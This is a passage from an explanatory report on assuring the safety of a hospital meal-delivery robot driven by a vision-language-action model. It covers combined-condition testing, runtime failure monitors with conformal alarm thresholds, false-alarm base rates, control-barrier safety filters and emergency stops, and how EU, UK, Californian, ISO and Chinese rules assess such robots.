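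Testing each difficulty separately isn't enough to predict how a policy will handle them together. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT and found that it did worse than it would have if the changes had acted independently. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* has more extreme results. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 70.0% of attempts with one change and 92.5% with another. If the effects were independent, it would have succeeded in about 65% of attempts with both, but it succeeded in 12.5%. Four other policies scored between 9% and 13% on the same combination.

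Such similar scores from such different policies are a little suspicious. The test has eight tasks, and the scores are close to what we would expect if the combined conditions left only one task possible. Results for each task would show whether that happened. Even so, the hospital shouldn't assume that a robot that copes with either dim light or a moved table alone can cope with both together.

A change in the robot or its surroundings can also make old trials irrelevant. A new version of the model, a different wrist camera or a taller cup may affect how often the robot spills, and so could a difference between the trial room and the ward that the model detects.

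The safety case should therefore list the test conditions behind each bound: the version of the model, the cups, the lighting, the range of table positions, and the number of people and their postures. The hospital can then compare the list with its own wards. If nobody has tested the robot with patients lying flat, the maker can run those trials, or the hospital can exclude these patients from the operating conditions and have a nurse bring their tea.

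## Monitors and physical limits while the robot works

The maker's trials cannot include every patient and room the robot will meet on the ward, so the hospital needs safeguards that act during a delivery. One is a runtime monitor, a program that raises an alarm when it predicts or detects a failure. Many monitors for VLAs do this using the policy's activations. The hospital also needs physical limits, such as a maximum arm speed, that apply even when the policy is wrong.

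### From recorded runs to a failure score

To build their monitor, *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) first record the activations in a policy's final layer at every step as it attempts many tasks. A person then labels each run as a success or a failure, without having to say when it went wrong. For the tests on a real arm, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, such as putting a lid on a pot.

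Next they train a small network to turn the activations into a failure score. In the simpler of their two versions, the score at step $t$ is

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(m(e_\tau)\big)$$

Here $e_\tau$ is the list of activations at step $\tau$, $m$ is the small network, and $\sigma$ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the score in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. Every step adds to the total, so the score never falls, even if the robot recovers from a bad grip. The other version uses an LSTM, a network with memory, and its score can fall. Both take less than a millisecond per step.

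One monitor can serve many tasks because failures in different tasks may produce similar activations inside the policy. When Gu and colleagues plotted the activations of the policy $\pi_0$-FAST in simulation, failing runs from different tasks lay close together. They saw no such grouping on the real arm, which they think explains the monitor's weaker results there.

Those results are given as ROC-AUC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so guessing gives 50%. In simulation, the simpler version averaged 81% on tasks from its training and 78% on new tasks. On the real arm, it scored 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones.

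SAFE can warn of failures very early. With $\pi_0$-FAST in simulation, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so SAFE was presumably detecting situations that the policy handles badly rather than mistakes already made.

A monitor can also score highly because of a quirk of the simulator. LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failed run continue to the time limit. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that a "monitor" that only counts steps can therefore separate successful runs from failed ones perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing all runs of a task at the same length, and an assessor should ask whether the robot's maker did the same.

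### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from examples so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. It works even if the score has no clear meaning.

In the simplest version, the maker runs the finished monitor on 199 new successful deliveries and notes the highest score in each. It sorts these 199 numbers and sets the threshold at the 198th smallest. If the next successful delivery is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It passes the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, so the probability of a false alarm is 2 in 200, or 1%. In general, with $n$ successful runs and a chosen false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

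$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

SAFE needs a threshold that changes over time, because its simpler score rises even in good runs. Gu and colleagues calculate the average score $\mu_t$ of successful runs at each step and add a margin $h_t$. The guarantee then covers the whole run:

$$P\big(s_t \le \mu_t + h_t \text{ for all } t \mid \text{the run succeeds}\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new run and the recorded runs would be equally likely in any order. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) warns that the guarantee therefore covers only successful runs in conditions like those used to set the threshold. If the maker records its 199 deliveries in a trial room and the hospital then uses the robot on a crowded ward, the 1% guarantee no longer holds. In three of Gu and colleagues'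 five tests on new tasks, SAFE raised more false alarms than the chosen rate allowed.

Even if conditions stay the same, the 1% is an average over all the sets of 199 deliveries the maker might have recorded. With the set it recorded, the true rate could be higher, and there is about a 9% chance that it exceeds 2%. Recording more deliveries would narrow the range.

The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, because the maker sets the threshold using only successful runs. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that also uses failed runs. The method looks for a threshold that meets two targets, one for false alarms and one for the share of failures caught before they happen, and returns no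 threshold if the data can't support both. In simulation, it returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the targets. When it did return a threshold, both targets held on familiar tasks every time. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for ordinary conformal methods. Learning that the data can't support both targets would be useful to the hospital, since it would happen before the robot reached the ward.

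### Learning from successes alone, or from the moment of failure

SAFE needs failed runs, which are awkward to collect when a failure means hot tea on someone's lap. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use only successful demonstrations. They train a linear probe on the activations of $\pi_{0.5}$ to estimate how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. If successful runs last $\mu$ steps on average, the failure score at step $t$ is

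$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\hat{\zeta}_t$ is the probe's estimate and the part in brackets is what should remain by then. Suppose a delivery usually takes 60 seconds. After 30 seconds half of it should remain, so if the probe's estimate is 0.8, the score is 0.3 and the robot is well behind schedule.

A progress probe can't detect a mistake that doesn't delay the robot, such as an on-time delivery to the wrong patient. It may also raise a false alarm, for instance if a visitor stops the robot for a chat.

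Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, object that SAFE treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including the early part when the robot was still doing well. FailureSpot first learns from rough signs of trouble in the robot's planned movements: successive chunks that disagree, an arm that barely moves, or large erratic motions. It then selects the runs it is least sure about, and a person marks the moment each one went wrong. The researchers needed these detailed labels for only 15% of the training runs.

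The table compares the three methods by how well they separated failed runs from successful ones. All SAFE scores are for its simpler version. The studies used different policies and tasks, so scores are comparable only within the same study.

| Study | Monitor | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simulation | SAFE | 81% | 78% |
| SAFE, real arm | SAFE | 87% | 64% |
| Progress Probes, simulation | SAFE | 93% | 90% |
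| | Progress probe | 91% | 90% |
| FailureSpot, simulation with $\pi_0$ | SAFE | 78% | 68% |
| | FailureSpot | 86% | 82% |

The progress probe did about as well as SAFE in simulation, without having been trained on any failures. On a real arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues scored the monitors moment by moment, and on new tasks the probe averaged 81% and SAFE 60%. One of their six tasks, pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any, resembles the hospital's concern. The probe scored 26% on it after training on all six tasks, which is worse than guessing, but averaged 84% when they left pouring out of the training. With only 20 test runs per task, neither figure is very reliable. They suggest that a spill can be too small or too random to leave a clear trace in the activations.

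FailureSpot's results are less consistent than they appear in the table. With OpenVLA, its simpler version separated failed from successful runs no better than guessing, and Ma and colleagues tested it only in simulation. When Podolinsky and colleagues compared how often each method's alarm came before the failure, SAFE's LSTM version did better than FailureSpot in four of five simulated tests on new tasks. However, they class FailureSpot with methods that use only the robot's actions, so they may not have run it in full.

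A monitor's results on familiar tasks don't reliably predict its results on new ones. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested monitors on a real arm run by $\pi_{0.5}$. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. SAFE fell from 99.2% on familiar tasks with cubes to 79.7% on new tasks. Their own monitor, which learns to find the moment of failure without detailed labels, fell only from 96.6% to 91.4%. The hospital robot's maker should therefore leave some ward tasks out of the monitor's training and test it on those.

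### Ninety real alarms and a thousand false ones

Suppose 100 of every 100,000 deliveries fail, mostly in harmless ways, such as the robot getting stuck behind a chair or placing a cup out of reach. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of successful deliveries, which would be better than most of the results above.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
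| Delivery fails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Delivery succeeds | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, about one in 12. Bayes' rule gives the same result. If $\pi$ is the share of deliveries that fail, $c$ the share of failures caught and $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate,

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi)\alpha} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8\%$$

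Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a lower limit of 58% to 71% for this probability in their experiments. Their robots failed much more often, so a larger share of the alarms were real. When a robot fails less often, each alarm is less likely to be real. If the maker halved the number of failures, only about one alarm in 23 would be real.

The robots need 250 days for 100,000 deliveries, so the two wards together would have four or five alarms a day. Answering them isn't much work, but a real alarm comes only about once every three days. A nurse who has hurried to the robot eleven times and found nothing wrong will probably walk the twelfth time, or finish another task first. If staff arrive in time for only two thirds of the real alarms, the monitor helps with 60 failures instead of 90. The safety case should therefore state how often staff respond in time, which the hospital can measure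 by staging a few alarms on ordinary shifts.

The workload also depends heavily on the 1% false-alarm rate. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built a monitor in the style of SAFE and set its threshold for 5% false alarms, but on new test runs it raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs. At that rate the hospital would have about 106 false alarms a day, or one about every seven minutes during the robots' working hours of 7 am to 8 pm. Staff would soon switch the monitor off.

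The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real while the monitor still caught 90% of failures. The maker would need more than 1,100 successful deliveries to set an alarm threshold for that rate by conformal prediction, which is feasible. But a higher threshold also misses more failures, and none of these studies shows a monitor that catches 90% of failures with so few false alarms.

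The robot could save nurses' time by responding first itself. When the score passes a low threshold, it could slow down and hold the cup level, which would delay the task by a few seconds. It would call a nurse only if the score stayed high. The results on LIBERO-Pro2.0 showed that pausing helps some policies and harms others, so the maker would have to test this response too.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

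An alarm is useful only if someone or something can still prevent the harm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues studied this in simulation, where they could restart a failed run from any saved moment. They counted a moment as recoverable if, on a cautious estimate, the robot had at least a 50% chance of finishing the task from there.

Of 66 failed runs by OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 contained any moment from which the robot could recover by simply carrying on. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm freezes, puts down whatever it is holding, draws back and lets the policy start again. In the other 32 runs, no alarm, however early, would have saved the task unless the robot had a better response available.

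In more than half of the runs where the comparison was possible, the monitors raised the alarm after the last moment when the robot could still have carried on successfully. Those moments tend to come early, and even a randomly timed alarm usually comes too late, so this result is less bad than it sounds.

They also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can raise before it wastes more time than it saves, since stopping a failing run and starting again saves time but stopping a good one wastes it. With their figures, the limit was only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, even for a monitor that spotted every failure immediately. One real monitor had to stay below about 1% to save time overall, but it raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs. This calculation counts only time. A hospital would accept many wasted minutes to prevent one scald, so its limit would be higher, but it can use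 the same calculation with its own values for harm and delay.

A monitor can gain time by judging a movement before the robot makes it. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that combines two trained networks. One recognises trouble in the camera images, without using the policy's activations, and the other predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its next chunk of actions. In three tasks on a real robot, the two networks together had a balanced accuracy of 71%, 90% and 80%. The paper lists stopping, planning again, switching to a backup and asking a person for help as possible responses to a warning.

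Staff are too slow to prevent a spill, because a cup tips over in less than a second and a nurse may need a minute to reach the bed. They can help with problems that can wait, such as a blocked corridor, and their help is especially useful before the robot acts. If a visitor says "Give him his tea" and the patient's record forbids drinks, the robot can keep the cup on its tray and ask a nurse. Each question takes up staff time, though. If the robot asked about one delivery in 50, the nurses would have eight questions a day on top of the alarms.

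### Limits that don't depend on the model

In *AI robots can go rogue*, the Oxford AI safety researcher Barez (2026) argues that a robot's safety should not depend on the model's decisions. He points out that the movement of pouring from a kettle is the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. In his view, the models that run these robots are good at open-ended reasoning but poor at judging physical situations as they unfold. He therefore wants protection that works even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that the robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake.

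Factories have long used such limits, including caps on an arm's speed and force, and the hospital can adopt them with little change. If a separate controller cuts the motor's force whenever that force exceeds the permitted level, the claim about blows from the arm depends on the controller and its sensors, which engineers can test much more thoroughly than a VLA.

Keep-out zones are harder, because a robot that hands over cups has to reach towards people. The hospital could forbid the arm to come within 30 cm of a patient's face but allow it near the hands at low speed. The system would then have to detect the face, and if it uses another neural network to do so, the zone is only as reliable as that network. But AMLAS is much better suited to a face detector, or a stop-sign detector, than to the VLA.

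### How a safety filter overrides a command

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It lets safe commands through and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. $\pi_{0.5}$ sends its targets to simple motor controllers with no collision detection, so the hospital robot's maker could add a filter between the policy and those controllers. A filter with its own sensors could check every command, fifty times a second, while the policy is still acting on an older picture.

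Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a formula $h(x)$ that is positive when the state $x$ of the robot and its surroundings is safe, zero at the boundary and negative inside the forbidden set. Suppose the state changes as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, $g(x)u$ is its effect and $f(x)$ is the change that would happen without it. The filter accepts only commands that satisfy

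$$\nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\gamma$ is a positive number chosen by the engineer. Far from the boundary, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the robot starts in a safe state and the inequality always holds, $h$ never becomes negative. When the policy sends a command $u_{\text{policy}}$ that violates the inequality, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't:

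$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the inequality above}$$

For the hospital's 30 cm rule, $h = d - 0.3$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from the gripper to the patient's face. With $\gamma = 2$ per second and a patient who keeps still, the gripper may approach at no more than $2(d - 0.3)$ metres per second. This limit is 1 metre per second at 80 cm, 0.2 at 40 cm, and zero at 30 cm. If the policy sends the gripper straight towards the face at 0.5 metres per second from 40 cm away, the filter slows it to 0.2. The filter does not change any sideways movement in the command.

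The guarantee can fail when the person moves. If the patient leans forward at 0.5 metres per second when the gripper is 40 cm away, the arm must retreat at 0.3 metres per second or more to satisfy the inequality. An arm with a wall behind it can't do that, so no command satisfies the inequality.

The guarantee also assumes that the measured distance is correct and that the arm follows commands exactly. If the sensor can be wrong by 5 cm, the engineer should add at least 5 cm to the zone. The arm needs time to slow down, so the formula for $h$ usually has to include its speed and braking distance. A filter that protects the patient's face may jerk the arm hard enough to spill the tea, so the maker should repeat the spill trials with the filter on.

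### What a barrier can't detect, and when stopping is dangerous

A barrier function uses positions and speeds, so it can deal with the kettle in Barez's example if a sensor tracks the child's hand. It can't distinguish a meal with peanuts from a safe one, so the filter would let both trays through.

Barez's principle still helps here, because protection that doesn't depend on the model needn't be geometric. The hospital's barcode check blocks a tray that doesn't match the patient, whatever action the VLA outputs. But the check works only because someone has recorded which patients can't eat peanuts. For many other semantic hazards, such as a blanket left on a heater, no such record exists, so the hospital has to rely on the model to avoid the hazard or keep the robot away from tasks where it could arise.

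The emergency stop has a different weakness, which is that a stopped robot isn't always safe. An arm behind a fence usually is, but on a ward it depends on what the robot was doing when it stopped.

| What the robot is doing | Danger if it simply stops | A safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Driving through a doorway | It blocks staff in an emergency | Move to a clear stretch of wall, or release the wheels so that staff can push it away |
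| Holding hot tea over a patient | The cup stays over the patient, who may grab it | Draw back slowly and put the cup on the robot's own tray |
| Pressing on someone's arm | The person stays trapped | Relax the joints so that the person or a nurse can push the arm away |

Cutting the power can make things worse. A gripper that opens when it loses power will drop the cup, so the maker should choose one that stays closed. For most faults, a controlled halt followed by a power cut is probably better than an immediate cut. The red button must still be able to stop the robot when the software has crashed.

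The safer responses are also movements and can go wrong. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried a fixed routine that helped OpenVLA-OFT on one set of tasks but did harm when they deliberately made the same policy's movements less accurate. In one such test, the robot could still recover in 51 of 87 failed runs by carrying on, but in only 41 with the routine. For a robot holding hot tea, "put down whatever it is holding" would also need to be defined more carefully. The maker therefore has to test each response with full cups and people in the way, just as it tests the deliveries.

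## What regulators and independent assessors check before deployment

Most of the safety evidence for the hospital robot comes from its maker, which wants to sell it. Before the robot reaches a ward, the law may require an outsider to check that evidence. How much the outsider examines depends on where the maker sells the robot and, in the EU, on which of the robot's parts keep people safe.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

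EU law treats a ward robot as a machine, mainly under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation never uses the word "robot", but Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, explains that its definition of machinery covers almost any physical robot. The regulation excludes cars and some household appliances, so a home version of the same robot might fall under other rules.

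The maker has to identify the hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and remove them or reduce the risk. It collects the evidence in a technical file and carries out a conformity assessment, the pre-sale procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. Then it attaches the CE mark. For most machines the maker does all of this alone and declares "on its sole responsibility" that the machine complies.

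A notified body must take part in assessing six categories of product before sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often testing companies, approved by a national authority. Four of the categories cover products with familiar mechanical dangers, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two cover safety components, and systems built into machines, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The interpretation of this wording determines whether anyone outside the company assesses a robot with learned behaviour before it is sold.

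### When a learned part needs an independent assessor

A safety function carries out a protective measure, which is something designed to eliminate or reduce a risk. A camera system that stops the arm when a face comes too close clearly performs one. A VLA that moves a cup of tea from a tray to a table may not, because its purpose is to deliver the tea, even though it can scald someone. The maker's design can therefore affect who does the assessment. If ordinary electronics limit the arm's force, no learned part performs that safety function, and the maker can do the assessment itself.

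This gives makers a reason not to rely on neural networks for protection, which is mostly good. But it also means the least predictable part of the robot can go without independent assessment because the maker has assigned it no protective role.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The hospital robot's networks learn during development, and their weights stay fixed after sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, thinks such a system can still count as self-evolving because it can adapt its behaviour, regardless of when it learned to do so. Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit from this reading. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, and a fixed network might have only the first.

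The wording seems to favour the narrow reading, because elsewhere the regulation mentions the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after sale and a "learning phase" during which the machine must not make dangerous changes to its own settings. However, the regulation's reasons for stricter rules, quoted by Mahler, include dependence on data and opacity. These also apply to a fixed network, which favours the broad reading. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a cautious maker would have a notified body assess the part. If the maker assessed the part itself and the broad reading proved correct, it would have sold every robot without a valid assessment.

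### How the AI Act fits in

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on makers of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component or a regulated product in its own right. The product must also need an independent assessment under other law.

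The draft defines safety components broadly. Boiler software meant only to save gas counts as one if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. By that test the VLA would count too, because a wrong movement can scald someone. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that lawmakers have since narrowed the definition. Under either definition, the second condition depends on the Machinery Regulation. If that regulation lets the maker assess the whole robot without an outside assessor, the robot isn't high-risk by this route, however dangerous its model may be.

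In July 2026, the EU published a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start of the duties for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028 (Council of the EU, 2026). The reasons given in the text include delays in producing standards and appointing national authorities, and the cost of complying without them.

The Omnibus also removes most of the AI Act's direct effect on machines and instead requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date in 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the relevant articles, which cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this change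 came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

Until those requirements apply, the maker of a robot that relies on machine learning has to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements. This period starts in January 2027 and could last about 18 months.

### The hospital robot on the EU route

The hospital robot is probably not a medical device, because carrying meals isn't a medical purpose. Its maker first identifies which parts perform safety functions.

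| Part | What it protects against | Learned? | Who probably assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force limiter | Hard contact with the arm | No | The maker |
| Barcode check | The wrong tray | No | The maker |
| Face detector | The gripper coming within 30 cm of a face | Yes | A notified body on the broad reading, the maker on the narrow one |
| Runtime monitor | Failures it detects in time | Yes | The same, if the safety case relies on its alarms |
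| VLA | Possibly spills, if it holds the cup still when someone reaches | Yes | Open to dispute |

It is harder to decide whether the VLA performs a safety function. The hospital's spill claim allows one spill in 4,000 early reaches, and the robot can meet that limit only if the VLA reacts well to a hand. The maker could argue that not spilling is just part of delivering tea. An assessor could reply that holding the cup still is a protective measure, so the VLA does perform a safety function. If the maker's view prevails, a notified body might approve the face detector without examining the part most likely to spill the tea, because for built-in systems the regulation requires independent assessment "in respect only of those systems".

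Suppose the maker chooses a type-examination, one of three available procedures, for the face detector. The maker applies to one notified body of its choice and provides the technical file and a working robot. The body studies the file, checks that the robot matches it, and runs the tests it considers appropriate. If the design meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate for up to five years. If not, it must refuse and give detailed reasons.

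The technical file contains the risk assessment, drawings and test reports. For an autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensors, it also describes, "where appropriate", the system's capabilities, limitations and data, and how the maker developed and tested the system. The maker doesn't have to supply a safety case, the network's weights or any recordings of its activations. A national authority with a good reason can demand the source code of safety software, but the regulation defines source code as written in a programming language that humans can understand. A network's weights are a long list of numbers, so they hardly fit that definition.

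The notified body can still learn a lot from the working robot, because even a small independent test can expose a false claim. Suppose the maker reports that the detector misses a face in at most one approach in 1,000. The body stages 300 approaches of its own, including some to people who are lying flat or wearing oxygen masks. If the detector misses none, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%, which is too high to confirm the maker's figure. But if it misses three, the figure is almost certainly wrong for these people, since a detector that met it would miss three or more in only about one such test in 280.

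An autonomous mobile machine must work inside a protected zone, detect people and obstacles near it, or both. Mahler suggests zones for robots that carry materials around a hospital's pharmacy or laboratory wing, and detection for robots in public corridors. A robot that serves patients in bed can't keep them out of its zone, so it needs detection.

Where relevant, such a machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a person watch it remotely, stop or start it, and send it to a safe position. The robot must not run when this function is off. The supervisor must also be able to see the robot's working area, directly or indirectly. A nurse working behind a curtain at the other end of the ward can't see that area, so the hospital may have to give someone a screen and time to watch it.

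The requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour would also apply, at least on the broad reading, and under them the robot must stay within its "defined task and movement space". Mahler points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, and may keep changing their minds, which makes this requirement hard to apply. For the hospital, the maker could define the task as carrying covered drinks and meals from the kitchen to a bed, and make the robot decline everything else.

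Where relevant, the robot must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why. The maker might want to use the VLA's written subtasks for this, but it would first have to show that they determine the robot's movement. This duty to explain is the closest the regulation comes to requiring evidence about the model's internal workings, but a notified body might accept a clearly displayed explanation without checking whether it is true.

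The hospital can ask for more than the legal minimum. Its purchase contract could require the full safety case, the notified body's report, and access to the model for an assessor the hospital trusts. Including the report matters because the notified body may release it only with the maker's agreement.

### Road vehicles: UL 4600, Britain and California

The rules for self-driving cars rely more openly on safety cases. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020 by the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories, requires one. It lists common mistakes in writing safety cases and the topics they have to address, including machine learning, maintenance and people who behave unexpectedly around the vehicle. Someone independent of the development team then has to assess the safety case. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a set of road tests or define how safe is safe enough, so compliance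 is only as convincing as the company's own argument and evidence. The standard is mostly about vehicles, but the hospital's assessor could use the same approach.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle that is able to drive itself safely and legally, and a named company becomes responsible for how it drives. The Act leaves most of the detail to later regulations, including what evidence an applicant must submit. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report shaped the Act, recommended a safety case. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027.

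The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information. This matters because an authority that mainly reads documents depends on the company to include the bad results.

California combines a safety case with a minimum amount of driving. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages: tests with a safety driver, tests without one, and commercial deployment. Each test stage requires 50,000 miles of driving for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also prepare a structured safety case that covers hardware, software and operations.

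Applicants in California submit a "comprehensive description" of the safety case to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which may consult outside experts about it, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies that run robotaxis must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

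The mileage is useful experience but weak evidence about serious crashes. If a car completes 50,000 driverless miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is about one per 17,000 miles. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles, and a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher. The safety case has to make up for this lack of evidence, so it matters a great deal whether the department reads the argument itself or only a description of it.

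### Standards for humanoids and legged robots

An assessor needs something to compare a robot with. In the EU, a machine that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Makers of walking robots have very little to follow. *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), published by the French news site Le Fil Robotique on 21 September, reported on a guide covering five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots, none of which ISO had published when the guide was written.

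ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that have to keep balancing to stay upright, is the most relevant standard for a humanoid in a factory. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so experts are still reviewing the text. A separate project on the data used to train and test humanoids began its working draft in April 2026. According to a study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025), existing standards fit humanoids badly because most are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still. An emergency stop that cuts the power makes sense for those robots, but it could make a humanoid fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

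The hospital robot has wheels, so it doesn't have this problem. The most suitable standard for it is the one for service robots, whose current edition was published in 2014. The replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is a final draft awaiting approval. It covers physical contact between robots and people, among other things, so it should help with the claim about blows from the arm, but probably not with the robot's decisions about whether a patient may have tea before surgery.

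China plans to produce standards much faster. A draft guideline that its industry ministry published in August aims for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including methods for testing and grading what the robots can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

On 2 December the ministry went further and proposed nine mandatory standards. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that they include mechanical safety, electrical safety, data recording and ethical design. Under the ethics standard, a humanoid would have to keep making clear that it is a robot and could not encourage emotional dependence. A user would have to agree before any intimate contact, and each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace who was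 responsible for an incident.

These standards are still only plans, so makers have no final requirements to meet yet. The public comment period is only seven days. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know the technology well, but they would also benefit from requirements that their own products can already meet. The plans apply to robots with a human-like form, so they would probably exclude a wheeled hospital robot with one arm, even if it ran on the same model as a humanoid.

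### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who judges | Safety case | Tests | Evidence from inside the model | What the assessor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, listed learned safety parts | Notified body | No, but a technical file with a risk assessment | Those the body considers appropriate | Not required | Documents and a working machine |
| EU, unlisted machines | The maker | The same | The maker's own | Not required | No outside assessor before sale |
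| UL 4600 (voluntary) | Assessor independent of the developers | Yes | No fixed set; the maker justifies its choice | Not specifically required | The safety case and its evidence |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Transport secretary | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Not required by the Act | Left to regulations |
| California | DMV, with outside experts if it wants them | Yes | 50,000 or 500,000 miles in each test stage | Not among the published highlights | A description of the safety case |
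| ISO service robot standard | Maker or certification body | No; a risk assessment | Mainly for physical hazards | Not required | Depends on who applies the standard |
| China's planned mandatory standards | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

None of these regimes clearly requires a maker to show how its model produces its behaviour. That is understandable while the methods for showing this are new, but it means an assessor could unknowingly approve a robot that stops only for people in hospital gowns.

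### What an outside assessor adds

Under EU rules, notified bodies and their assessors may not design, sell or use the machines they assess, or advise on them as consultants. A body's senior managers and assessors can't be paid according to the number of assessments or their results. The maker still chooses the body and pays its fees, so a body known for refusals might lose customers. To make it harder to shop around, the rules let a maker apply to only one body at a time and require each body to tell the others when it refuses a certificate.

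An assessor's power to refuse approval matters as much as its independence. A maker can pass the kind of process audit that Haddon-Cave criticised without making anything safer. A notified body that finds a failure has to withhold the certificate until the maker corrects it. California's DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed, or the weather its cars may drive in, rather than refuse permission outright.

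Shared requirements also protect careful companies. If one maker spends six months on trials with patients lying flat and its competitor doesn't, the competitor can sell sooner and at a lower price. Requiring the same minimum of both removes some of that advantage, if it covers the tests that matter.

### What assessors lack

The minimum is still vague for robots that rely on machine learning. The Machinery Regulation accepts that current technology may not be able to meet all of its objectives, and requires the maker to come as close as possible. Unless a detailed standard defines how close is close enough, two notified bodies could assess the same face detector and reach different decisions. Research hasn't settled the minimum either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, while fewer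 dealt with standards.

Open-ended tasks are harder to cover with a standard. A standard can specify how hard an arm may push, because the same limit works in every room, but it can't list every instruction a robot should refuse. It might be better to standardise how assessors build refusal tests, for example by requiring them to test the same instruction in a safe and a dangerous situation, and to let them keep the situations secret.

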